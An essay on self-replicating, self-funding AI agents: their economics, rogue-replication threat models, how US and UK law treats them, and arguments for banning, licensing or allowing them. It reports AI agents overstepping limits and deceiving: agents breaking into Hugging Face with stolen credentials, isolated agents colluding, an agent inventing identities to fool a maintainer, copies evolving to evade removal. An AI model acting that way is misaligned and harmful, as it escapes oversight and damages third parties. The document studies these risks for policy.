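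An agent reaches level 2 when its expected revenue at least equals its costs, which Qu and colleagues divide into the model, other tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Failed attempts can cost more than everything else combined. In the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, a leading agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. At that rate, an agent makes an average of 40 attempts for each job it gets paid for, so if each attempt costs $5, it must earn $200 per paid job to break even. The index dates from 2025 and stronger models have appeared since, so the success rate is probably higher now.

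Failure is more expensive on long tasks. In the base case of *Agent economics* (2026), an agent costs 4.3 times as much as a person on a task that takes a person 24 hours. Splitting the task into four to eight parts reduces the agent's cost to between one and two times the person's, but not every task can be split easily. The estimate is from early 2026, and better models would also lower the agent's cost.

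In the March 2026 version of their paper on self-sovereign agents, Qu and colleagues wrote that benchmarks showed agents earning enough to cover their costs on a range of tasks. In the April version, they instead cited the 2.5% figure and found limited evidence that agents can support themselves over long periods. The later wording fits the evidence better. Both versions mention an agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, but neither gives the agent's costs.

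Who controls the money also affects who can stop a lineage. Each copy might keep its own wallet, or all of them might share one with the developer, who could then stop them by withdrawing the funds. Copies might also keep private wallets but pay the developer a share of their surplus. Qu and colleagues expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. If they are right, many early self-funding agents will have a developer who profits from them and whom investigators could trace through the payments. Those agents would be closer to version 3 of the hypothetical, which has an accountable person, than to version 2, which has no owner.

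### Automaton and Conway

In February 2026, a developer named Sigil Wen released Conway Research's *Automaton*, an open-source harness meant to combine these pieces. Its project page advertises an AI that can "earn its own existence, replicate, and evolve — without needing a human".

When a user first starts Automaton, it creates a cryptocurrency wallet and begins work on an instruction from its creator. As its balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model and drops less urgent tasks, and it stops when the balance reaches zero. An agent with enough money can copy itself by renting another server, funding a wallet for the copy, writing its first instruction and leaving it to run. Each copy inherits rules against harming people, deceiving them or breaking into systems, and these apply even when following them means running out of money.

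The agent still depends on people at almost every point. A person writes the first instruction and can top up the wallet with a command. The agents run on Conway Cloud, on servers Wen bought, and rent models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others through the same service. OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange, notes that anyone can download the harness but Conway controls the closed services behind it. An agent that paid its way on Conway Cloud would be at level 2 in practice, even with fifty copies, because Conway could shut them all down together.

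Conway's main novelty is in how an agent buys computing. It can pay in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value, without a human account or an identity check. This would remove the obstacle that the agents in RepliBench struggled with. Christopher (2026), in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, wrote three days after the launch that nobody had yet verified whether the service worked at a meaningful scale. (Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, objected to the whole direction, according to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026).)

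Evidence of profit is thin. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview with Wen, reports thousands of agents running and using up $1,000 server credits within minutes, but these figures don't measure income. In *Surviving as an AI Agent*, an agent called Fortune Cat reported having about $7.61 in credits after more than 230 hours on Conway Cloud. Without the starting balance, a reader can't tell whether it had made or lost money.

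Another agent, samiopenlife, reports both its spending and its income in the blog post *79 days, $2,370 spent, $50 earned*. It covered about 2% of its costs. All five of its sources of income failed within 40 days, and it continued on a budget of $30 a day. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* describes a Japanese project that gave six agents $600 each. Five ran out of money and one, nicknamed Sami, kept going. Sami may be the agent behind the blog, in which case it was funded largely by an allowance. These are anecdotes, and a better model might do better, but none of them shows an agent covering its costs, let alone saving enough to pay for a copy.

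### Rogue replication since 2024

A rogue population could steal computing as well as rent it. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* describes a threat model that Google DeepMind and other researchers proposed in May 2023. In that model, much the same abilities as ARA form a loop in which a larger fleet makes more money and can pay for more copies. METR published its own threat model, called rogue replication, in 2024. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey that cites METR's work, adds an evolutionary step in which copies that are better at earning money or avoiding detection displace the rest. In the growth formula, this means b rises and d falls over the generations.

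The survey also estimates how far off this was in 2025. GPT-5 had an even chance of completing software tasks of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, whereas autonomous replication was thought to require handling tasks that last weeks. Air and colleagues cite a 2026 METR finding that the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, a model would have an even chance of completing a 40-hour task about 17 months after GPT-5's release in August 2025, around the end of 2026. This is a rough extrapolation, and a model with an even chance of finishing one long task would still be far from able to run a business unattended.

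METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) has since assessed the risk of rogue deployments inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating adversaries. Those weaknesses matter more for rogue replication than for most work, because a population that can't hide or outwit defenders will lose copies quickly.

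As of June 2026, Rogue AI Agent Tracker, a website that follows reported cases, had recorded no agent that persisted for long outside controlled settings or independently acquired new computing infrastructure. This is some evidence that no large population existed at the time. It is weaker evidence against small ones, since an agent that paid for its servers on time and caused no trouble would be the hardest kind to find.

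## What existing law already forbids, and what it leaves open

The laws that apply to a self-replicating agent depend on whether it rents servers or breaks into them, even if the software is identical. Breaking into a computer is a crime in the US, the UK and many other countries, whatever program is used, while renting one is an ordinary commercial transaction. In either case, a court needs a person or company to hold responsible, and the hardest cases are those where it can't find one.

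### Breaking into machines

The main US hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030* includes two offences that fit version 1 of the hypothetical, in which the agent breaks into its machines. One is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. The other is causing damage, which the Act defines broadly enough to include making a system less available to its owner. If a television box couldn't play videos because it was running someone else's model, that would probably count as damage.

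For damage, the maximum sentence depends on the offender's state of mind.

| What the person did | Usual maximum for a first offence |
|---|---|
| Knowingly sent out code and intended the damage | 10 years |
| Intentionally broke in and recklessly caused damage | 5 years |
| Intentionally broke in and caused damage and loss, even without recklessness | 1 year |

The two longer prison sentences also require harm above a set level, such as $5,000 of losses or damage to ten computers within a year. A worm could cause that much harm in an afternoon. The Act also covers computers abroad if their use affects American commerce, so it can still apply when a worm crosses borders.

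A good motive is no defence to unauthorised access. A company that released an agent to clean up strangers' infected computers, like the white blood cells imagined in Import AI, would risk prosecution. But the Act exempts lawfully authorised police and intelligence work, so a government agency might be able to release such an agent if another law gave it the power.

The UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access that the person knows is unauthorised. The person need not have a particular computer in mind, so someone who releases a worm has no defence in not knowing where it would go. A second offence, with a maximum sentence of ten years, covers unauthorised acts done with intent to impair a computer or recklessness about impairing one. Causing an act to be done counts as doing it, so the offence can cover acts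 that software carries out later and elsewhere. If the act causes or risks serious damage to human welfare, the economy or national security, the maximum rises to 14 years, or to life imprisonment in the gravest cases.

A person who tells an agent to spread through strangers' computers therefore already commits a crime in both countries. The law is much less clear about a person who gave no such instruction.

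### The Morris worm

American courts have already dealt with a self-replicating program that spread out of control. In the autumn of 1988 Robert Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, wrote a worm to show how weak network security was. According to the federal appeals ruling in his case, *United States v. Morris* (2d Cir. 1991), he meant it to spread widely but use little computing time, so that nobody would notice it.

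Before copying itself, the worm checked whether a machine already had a copy. Morris feared that administrators would fake a "yes" to keep it out, so he programmed it to copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that answer. He had badly underestimated how often the worm would query each machine. Copies piled up, and computers crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centres. Cleaning up cost between $200 and more than $53,000 at each site. Morris and a friend sent out instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. In terms of the growth formula, Morris had set the copying rate far too high and then couldn't raise the removal rate.

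A jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. On appeal, Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended the damage as well as the access. The Second Circuit disagreed. The 1984 version of the law had put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage, but the 1986 version put "intentionally" before the access alone, and the judges concluded that Congress had dropped the requirement for damage on purpose. The Ninth Circuit, another appeals court, rejected a similar argument in 1996, as Kerr notes in the *New York University Law Review*.

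Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his authority, since he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. That argument failed too, because his worm guessed passwords and entered machines where he had no account.

Congress has since changed the paragraph under which the jury convicted Morris so that it requires intended damage. A case like his would now fall under one of the two lesser grades in the table. The ruling still matters for version 1 because Morris's conviction stood even though he neither chose each target nor approved each copy, and did not expect so many copies. Someone who deliberately releases a worm with a model inside is therefore unlikely to avoid conviction by arguing that the model made the plans.

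### When nobody intended the break-in

Morris did, however, intend his worm to break in. Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. In 2026 several AI companies disclosed break-ins that, by their own accounts, no employee had wanted. According to Tucker's Associated Press article *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026), an OpenAI system used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's servers, Anthropic's models hacked three organisations during tests, and Meta and Google reported similar incidents. These cases involved intrusion rather than replication, but an agent that started to spread on its own initiative would raise the same problem.

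Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, made the case for prosecution at a Senate hearing. He argued that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts, they would read like an indictment with a confession attached (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). But that replacement changes how the law applies, because an employee can form a criminal intention and a court can attribute it to the employer. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* explains that a company's guilt depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees, and that AI doesn't have intent in the conventional sense.

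Prosecutors would have four main candidates.

| Who | Theory | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The person who told the agent to spread | Intentional unauthorised access | Finding them |
| The person who gave it a harmless task | They knew it might break in | They intended the task and not the intrusion |
| The company that built or tested it | Earlier incidents had put it on notice | No employee intended the access |
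| Whoever published the weights | Supplying a tool for hacking | Most uses of a general model are lawful |

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argues that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it didn't know its agents were capable of it. That is persuasive about what later companies would know, but the CFAA's access offences require intention. According to the Morris ruling, Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in 1986 to exclude people who entered a system by mistake or through carelessness. A company that runs a test knowing that an agent might escape may be very careless, but it has hardly intended the access. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not look to the current CFAA for a charge.

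The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) takes the opposite view, citing Morris and a 2021 case in which a court let a CFAA claim proceed against Porsche over a remote software update with unintended effects. Both cases would help a prosecutor who had trouble proving intent to cause damage. They would help much less in proving that access was intentional, because Morris meant his worm to enter other people's machines and Porsche meant to send its update.

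Showing that a company was reckless does not fill the gap either. Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, told Tucker that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. But under the CFAA's damage offence, recklessness counts only if someone has intentionally broken into a computer. The UK's main offences have a similar limit, since the person must know that the access or act is unauthorised.

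A court would also have to decide who accessed the computer. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit considered an AI assistant in Perplexity's web browser that shopped on Amazon for users against Amazon's wishes. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) summarises the reasoning. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which the court read to mean a person, and it considered the assistant a tool "however advanced". The judges held that the user had accessed the site, because the user's own browser contacted Amazon and Perplexity's servers never did.

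This ruling is a poor guide to how the law applies to self-replicating agents. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the judges did not decide how the law applies to agents that have more autonomy or interact more directly with a website. A copy running on its own server, with no user operating it, may do both. The ruling does suggest that courts won't treat the agent itself as the offender, so they would have to decide which human to hold responsible.

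When an AI agent causes harm, prosecutors may charge the nearest human. After a self-driving Uber test car was involved in a fatal crash in 2018, prosecutors declined to charge the company and charged the safety driver, as *Operational Agency* (2026) recounts. For BobClaw, the agent that copies itself while its owner sleeps, the nearest human is Alice, even if the model's developer had far more influence over how the agent behaves.

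The person who published the weights is harder to prosecute, except perhaps in the UK. The *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to supply an article, including a program or data, "believing that it is likely to be used" in hacking. A file of weights is data, so it could count as an article. If millions of people download a model, somebody will almost certainly misuse it, but that is also true of ordinary laptops. A prosecutor would have a stronger case against someone who published a model trained specifically to break into computers.

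*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) proposes to close part of this gap with strict liability, meaning guilt without proof of intent, for people who set agents to work despite commonly known risks. Developers would face separate corporate offences for systemic risks. This would make prosecution much easier but would also convict some people who took reasonable care. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have made a narrower proposal to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators". Mills adds that prosecutors had filed no criminal charges over the OpenAI incidents by mid-October 2026.

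### Renting machines

Neither the CFAA nor the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to rent a server and run software on it, even software that then rents another server. Agents in versions 2 and 3 pay for their machines, so the ordinary rules of commerce apply to them instead. The same is largely true of version 4, in which the agent copies itself only within its owner's systems, because the owner can authorise the access.

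The first of these rules is the hosting contract. Hosting companies typically require accurate account details, forbid abusive uses and reserve the right to suspend customers. If BobClaw makes 200 copies overnight at $24 a day each, Alice owes $4,800 a day until she deletes them, and the host can close her account if she doesn't pay.

Breaking a contract is usually not hacking. The Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), as Ropes & Gray explain, that a person with permission to see information doesn't violate the CFAA by using it for an improper purpose. Contract claims can still be expensive. LinkedIn failed to establish that hiQ had broken hacking law by collecting public profiles, but a court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

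Payment is a second obstacle. Anti-money-laundering rules require banks and many payment firms to verify their customers' identities, so an agent can't open a bank account in its own name. It can use Alice's, which ties it to an accountable person, or a cryptocurrency wallet, which needs no named holder. A Biden administration executive order included similar identity checks for cloud companies' customers. *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that the Trump administration repealed it. A host that takes stablecoins without an identity check, as Conway says it does, removes both obstacles.

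Tax works much the same way. Whatever BobClaw earns for Alice is her income, and she has to declare it. An agent with no owner might earn just as much, but the tax authority would have no taxpayer to bill.

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on another person's behalf and under that person's control. Software is not a person, so BobClaw is not legally Alice's agent, even though people would call it that in everyday speech. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. If a human assistant signs an unauthorised contract, the other side may be able to sue the assistant, and the employer can sometimes avoid being bound by the contract. Alice can't shift blame to BobClaw in that way. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate a passenger whom its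 chatbot had misinformed, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two programs can form a contract on behalf of the parties that use them, even if no human reviewed what the programs did. If BobClaw rents a server, the contract is between Alice and the host. When the agent has no owner, it is unclear whether the host has a contract with anyone.

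### Suing for the damage

Victims of an accident often have a better chance in civil court, because negligence doesn't require intent. The CFAA allows civil suits, but only for violations of the Act, so intent is still an obstacle. A claim based on financial loss must also reach $5,000, a high threshold for the owner of a $55 television box. The Act also expressly excludes claims for negligent software design.

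Ordinary negligence law is more promising. The California Legislature, in a bill analysis, summarises the state's rule as making people responsible for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care in managing their property. A claimant must generally show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the harm closely enough to count in law.

Suppose BobClaw's copies flood a dentist's booking site with requests, and the dentist loses a day of appointments. Alice's standing instruction to make copies set no upper limit, and the dentist could argue that a careful person would have set one. Alice might reply that nobody could have predicted an attack on a dentist, but courts often ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and runaway copying is easy to foresee. The dentist's larger problem may be that many courts restrict negligence claims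 for purely financial loss.

Developers have a stronger version of Alice's reply, since they may be unable to explain afterwards why a model acted as it did. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that they should not benefit from this opacity, because it results partly from their own choices, which often put accuracy and efficiency ahead of predictability. It therefore recommends that courts recognise a duty of care more readily in cases of personal injury, while still examining the facts closely when deciding breach and causation. The argument seems right for a company that could have built a more predictable system at reasonable cost. It is weaker if no developer yet knows how to build one, and its focus on personal injury leaves out the dentist.

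Past incidents also make later ones easier to foresee. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the AI companies to a tiger's owner who leaves the cage unlocked. OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). A claimant would certainly quote that statement, but it may be less damning than it sounds, because testing a model's full hacking ability requires switching some safeguards off. The better question is whether OpenAI took enough care over the barrier between the test and the internet.

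Under product liability law, a claimant can sometimes recover for harm from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. The AI LEAD Act, a bill described in Senator Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, would classify AI systems as products. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it may not cover a hobbyist who gives away a harness.

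Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't use the most obvious excuse, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) describes the law she wrote as "a simple but powerful guardrail". The law's three verbs cover the company that trained the model, the hobbyist who retrained it, and Alice, who used it.

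The law is narrower than that description suggests, because it removes a defence without creating a new ground for suing. The claimant still has to prove negligence or some other wrong. FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* shows that defendants may also still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Alice can't defend herself by saying that BobClaw acted on its own, but she can argue that she had no way of foreseeing what it would do. Courts will have to decide how much that argument differs from the defence the law removed.

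### An agent nobody owns

AB 316 helps only if there is a defendant. In the example of version 2, the agent's owner has died. Suppose one of the agent's copies takes $3,000 from a customer for market analysis and delivers nothing. This would be fraud if a person had planned it, but nobody did. Before the copy cheated anyone, it had only rented a computer and offered a service, which may break no criminal law.

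The customer would probably start with the dead owner's estate. The law rarely leaves property without an owner, so the original agent's wallet may well belong to the heirs. But they may never have heard of it, and they can't reach the money if the hardware seals the keys. They may also have distributed the rest of the estate by the time a dispute arises. If a living developer released the agent and deliberately gave up control, the customer could sue the developer for careless release, though that claim weakens as the copies change their methods.

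The remaining candidates are the businesses the agent pays. The host rented out a server and the model provider answered requests, as each does for thousands of other clients. Unless one of them ignored a warning, the customer would struggle to show that it was careless. The host could close the agent's account in a minute, but it has little reason to look closely at an account that is paid in advance.

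## The arguments for banning, licensing or allowing such agents

Existing law punishes people who send agents to break into computers, so the argument over a ban is mostly about agents that pay for the computers they run on. A ban would make it an offence to release an agent that can copy itself without a person approving each copy. A licensing system would allow such an agent if an accountable person registered it and kept the number of copies below a cap. Some people would instead allow it without prior permission and leave the courts to deal with any harm.

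### What the proposed red lines would forbid

The best-known proposal for a ban comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and others signed its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) in Beijing. The first red line rules out any AI that could reproduce or upgrade itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". It covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability.

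If this line is read literally, some of the models in the Fudan study have already crossed it, because it concerns what a system is able to do. The word "assistance" causes a different problem, because Alice may have broken the rule by sleeping through the work, even though she asked for BobClaw's copy and approved of it.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched at the United Nations in September 2025, lists a looser version as an example, requiring only "explicit human authorization". Alice's single copy would satisfy it. It is less clear whether her standing instruction would authorise two hundred copies, and the legality of much of version 3 would depend on the answer. The campaign endorses no specific red line but asks governments to agree on a set by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, as has Z.ai, whose open-weight model Anthropic used in its eight-machine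 test.

The Beijing signatories also wanted developers to prove that their systems would not cross the lines. A later proposal, described in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, would have developers demonstrate this to their national authorities. Self-replication draws on general skills, so a developer could hardly prove that a very capable model is unable to do it. If authorities required such proof, they would in effect ban capable models, but if they accepted good safeguards instead, the requirement would work more like a licence.

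Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) make a broader case in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They worked at Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked the following year. They call an agent "fully autonomous" if it can write and run new code beyond limits set in advance, the highest of their five levels. They considered how giving up human control to agents affects 14 values, including privacy, safety and accuracy. At the lower levels, developers decide what code an agent can use and can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent at the highest level can create security breaches that its developers did not foresee. Mitchell and colleagues found no clear benefit that justifies this risk, and they prefer agents that people still partly control.

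Their definition does not reliably identify agents that copy themselves. Many coding agents write and run new code without copying themselves, while the video-sharing servers in Dogariu and Pouwelse's simulation copied themselves by following fixed rules. Comparing the benefits is more useful. Mitchell and colleagues accept that greater autonomy can make agents more helpful and efficient, but an agent with an owner could offer nearly all the same services as one without. The main exception is a service that customers want because nobody can be forced to close it.

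They also recall a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and human checks revealed the error. The incident is a good reason to keep people in charge of irreversible decisions. Renting a server for $24 a day is not obviously such a decision, unless copying an agent onto it cannot be undone.

### Whether a release can be undone

The argument from irreversibility has three premises:

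1. Any surviving copy can start the population again.
2. Ending the population for good therefore requires finding every copy.
3. Nobody could do that at an acceptable cost.

If these are all true, the only reliable time to stop such an agent is before its release.

*We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, a post from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre that now helps to run the red lines campaign, defends this conclusion. It argues that nobody could delete the model, because people would already be sharing the file. Even restarting every machine at the big cloud companies would not be enough, since copies could remain on home computers, and shutting down the internet would eventually leave cities without food. The post gives a personal estimate of 60% for the probability that an agent able to adapt fully, hide and resist shutdown would begin an irreversible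 loss of control. It concedes that early versions would probably be "very dumb" and that people could stop them if they caused enough disruption.

This argument's weak point is its assumption that defenders must remove every copy. A population shrinks as long as removal outpaces copying, even if a few copies always survive. A hidden copy that starts up once a year and lasts a day does little harm. Public health authorities manage many diseases they have never eradicated. Qu and colleagues write that central control of agents "affects prevalence, not existence". They consider this a limitation, but prevalence determines most of the harm. They reply that even a few such agents could matter a great deal, as early malware did. The main question is whether defenders could keep up with an agent that changes its methods.

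A ban on releasing agents also comes too late to recall the models themselves, because anyone can already download capable ones. It could still stop a running population of agents from building up money, accounts and inherited notes like those that helped the small model in Anthropic's experiment.

Irreversibility still gives legislators a reason to act early. They can repeal a ban that comes too soon, having lost only some useful services, but they may be unable to undo the effects of allowing these agents too soon. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, complained on the Lawfare podcast of a pattern in which it is first "too early to tell" and then too late to do anything. This is a strong argument for caution about version 2, provided that a ban would prevent releases.

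### Who would answer for the agent

In 2026 President Javier Milei of Argentina proposed letting AI agents own and manage companies. Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026) recounts the historian Yuval Noah Harari's objection that nobody could hold such an agent accountable, because it has no money to lose and can't be jailed. The same reasoning supports a ban on version 2. Anything that trades with the public should have someone behind it who can stop it and must pay for any harm it does. An ownerless agent has no such person, so it should not be released.

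The best reply is that an agent that rents servers has money that a court could freeze. Qu and colleagues suggest that the law could also require such an agent to carry insurance or post a bond. Without either, there may be little to seize. An agent that spends every spare $100 on another copy can't repay a customer it has cheated out of $3,000. A large enough bond would solve this, but somebody would have to provide the money before the agent had earned any. The law could make that person responsible for the agent, which would turn version 2 into version 3.

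Compensation also does not prevent further harm. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Sovereign Agents*, describe agents that people can't override because of the infrastructure the agents run on. Even where people can control an agent, they may have no duty to do so. COAI Research's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* points out that Automaton's creator can audit the agents but need not intervene, and that the agents soon have more descendants than one person can watch.

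People accept some harms that nobody is answerable for, such as crops eaten by wild animals. In *On the Loose* (2026), an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, the policy writer Dean Ball likens these agents to a new species entering an ecosystem. Many countries punish people who release certain non-native animals, without having to decide whether the animal is to blame. A law could treat the release of an ownerless agent in the same way.

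### Copies that resist removal

A population of agents can become harder to remove even if none of them is trying to survive. Copies vary, and if they disappear mainly through removal, later generations will increasingly descend from those that were hardest to find or delete. The CeSIA post mentions a simulation of evolution in which playing dead helped avoid elimination. Conway Research presents selection as a feature of Automaton: "Selection pressure decides which lineages survive."

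Automaton's defenders can reply that customers select which agents survive. An agent has to sell something to pay its bills, so the useful ones should multiply, and the rules that every copy inherits allow only honest work. COAI Research doubts both safeguards. An agent about to run out of money has an incentive to interpret "harm" narrowly, and it can rewrite much of the code around its protected rules. If agents trade mostly with one another, revenue will also become a poor measure of what people want. Nobody has observed a lineage of AI agents long enough to know which kind of selection would be stronger.

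Whether to ban, license or allow self-replicating agents depends partly on how inspectors remove copies. Deleting every agent they find favors agents that hide, while sparing registered agents and reliably finding the others favors agents that register. A poorly enforced ban could therefore breed evasive agents, much as careless use of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria. Selection is a good reason to control these agents, but not necessarily by banning them.

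### Old worms and easy tests

Opponents of a ban can reasonably conclude that existing security methods may be enough. People have dealt with self-copying programs since the Morris worm of 1988, and the internet still works. Patching the flaw that a worm exploits protects every machine that receives the patch. Unlike an ordinary worm, an AI worm also has to move large files and find powerful processors.

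This record is less reassuring about a worm that carries a model, because it could look for another flaw after defenders repaired the first. Defenders have not always contained ordinary malware quickly either. Kimwolf, for example, hijacked 2 million devices. A worm with a model also needs powerful hardware. That requirement helps defenders a good deal, but it will help less as smaller models improve.

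The other factual objection is that the tests overstate what the agents can do, because researchers gave them addresses, left machines open and told them to spread. But no one arranged for the agents to succeed in the incidents of 2026. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, considers the word "rogue" misleading but still finds the details worrying. He cites METR's finding that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and that 700 of them worked together to attack Hugging Face. During a UK AI Security Institute test, an agent invented several human identities to persuade a real software maintainer to approve malicious code.

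These incidents are good evidence that agents can break into real systems and deceive real people, but much weaker evidence that agents can survive attempts to shut them down. Ball notes that the agents in the Hugging Face attack did not copy their weights or try to obtain replacement computing power, so OpenAI could still have unplugged the machines.

The objection is also about current agents, and laws take time to pass. The Global Call for AI Red Lines cites a 2024 Google DeepMind evaluation in which experts' median forecast for AI that could replicate and spread across the internet by itself was 2027. If that forecast is roughly right, a legislature that waits for a realistic demonstration may not have a law in place when one happens. The fact that the tests were easy is a better reason to review a ban regularly than to have no law.

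### Driving agents offshore or underground

A national ban binds people within one country, but an agent hosted abroad can sell to the same customers over the internet. Developers might move abroad, leaving officials knowing less about their work. Qu and colleagues add that people who release agents anonymously, out of ideology or curiosity, may not fear the law much. Ball says he has met people, some of them wealthy, who intend to release swarms of these agents. Some see it as performance art, and others are convinced that computation can never be unsafe.

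Supporters of red lines favour a treaty to deal with this. The Global Call proposes common rules so that companies can't avoid regulation by moving, with national regulators to license advanced systems and an international body to check compliance. The Beijing signatories would make access to global markets depend on meeting the common standards. These measures could influence companies that need customers and large data centres, but they would do little about a hobbyist with a downloaded model. The campaign's FAQ cites the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons as a precedent. Deleting a model would be harder to verify, because inspectors can watch weapons being destroyed but can't tell whether someone has kept another copy of a file.

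A ban that some people break could still be worth having, depending on how likely each release is to succeed. Suppose that ten people want to release an agent, and that each release independently has a 20% chance of founding a lasting population. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 89%. If a ban deters five of the ten, the chance falls to 67%, and if it deters nine, to 20%. But if agents improved until each release had a 90% chance of success, deterring nine people would still leave a 90% chance that the tenth would succeed. These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that an imperfect ban is most useful while agents are weak.

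Ball is more worried that a full ban would shut ownerless agents out of the useful, lawful work some of them might do and push them towards crime. He considers such agents inevitable, though he does not call their arrival a good thing. He compares a ban to the War on Drugs, which he thinks made the drug trade more harmful.

Ball recommends a system of persistent identifiers, similar to American Social Security numbers. An agent working for a person would be traceable to that person, and an ownerless agent would have its own identifier. If an ownerless agent committed crimes, it would lose access to legitimate business and its assets would be frozen. Ball would also limit ownerless agents' ability to buy property or operate physical equipment, such as an internet-connected bulldozer. He wants to protect anonymous speech, but he would not allow anonymous accounts with access to large amounts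 of computing.

Cheap copying makes punishments such as blacklisting harder. If a new copy costs $100, a blacklisted agent could replace itself under a new identifier. Ball considers attaching identifiers to a whole model family, so that crimes by some agents would count against every ownerless agent running on the same model. This would make replacement less useful, but it would also punish agents that had done nothing wrong.

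The comparison with drugs is only partly convincing. An agent has to pay for computing every day, and the few that have published their finances have struggled to cover their costs even with legal work. Closing the legal market to agents might end many of them before they turned to crime. Ball also expects competition to drive down the price of ordinary online work, while crime sometimes pays well, so legal status alone might not keep agents from committing crimes. His argument is strongest for agents that already exist and can support themselves. It is weaker against punishing people who release new ones, and Ball thinks deliberate release may one day be considered a crime. A legislature could make release an offence and still use his identifiers for agents that appeared anyway.

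### Wen, Buterin and learning in the open

Sigil Wen, who created Automaton, argues that falling costs make autonomous agents inevitable and that the main obstacle is now permission rather than intelligence (quoted in Cookie, 2026, *Web 4.0, perhaps the narrative most needed by cryptocurrency*). According to TBPN Digest, Wen thinks that if such agents are coming anyway, it is safer to build them in public, where people can see what goes wrong, than behind closed doors. Wei Dai, a Conway Research supporter at the investment firm 1kx, likewise said that "blocking is futile."

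In a reply on X, Vitalik Buterin objected to lengthening the "feedback distance" between humans and AI. When an agent acts for a long time without anyone judging the results, its mistakes can build up before a person corrects them. Buterin said that lengthening this distance currently produces "slop" instead of anything useful, ForkLog reports. He thinks it will raise the risk of an "irreversible anti-human outcome" once AI is powerful enough to be dangerous. He agrees that rapid progress will happen regardless, but concludes that people should choose its direction instead of speeding it up.

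Buterin also doubted that Wen's agents were autonomous, since they rely on models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. That is a fair criticism of the advertising, but the dependence also makes the experiment safer, because those companies can cut off the agents' access.

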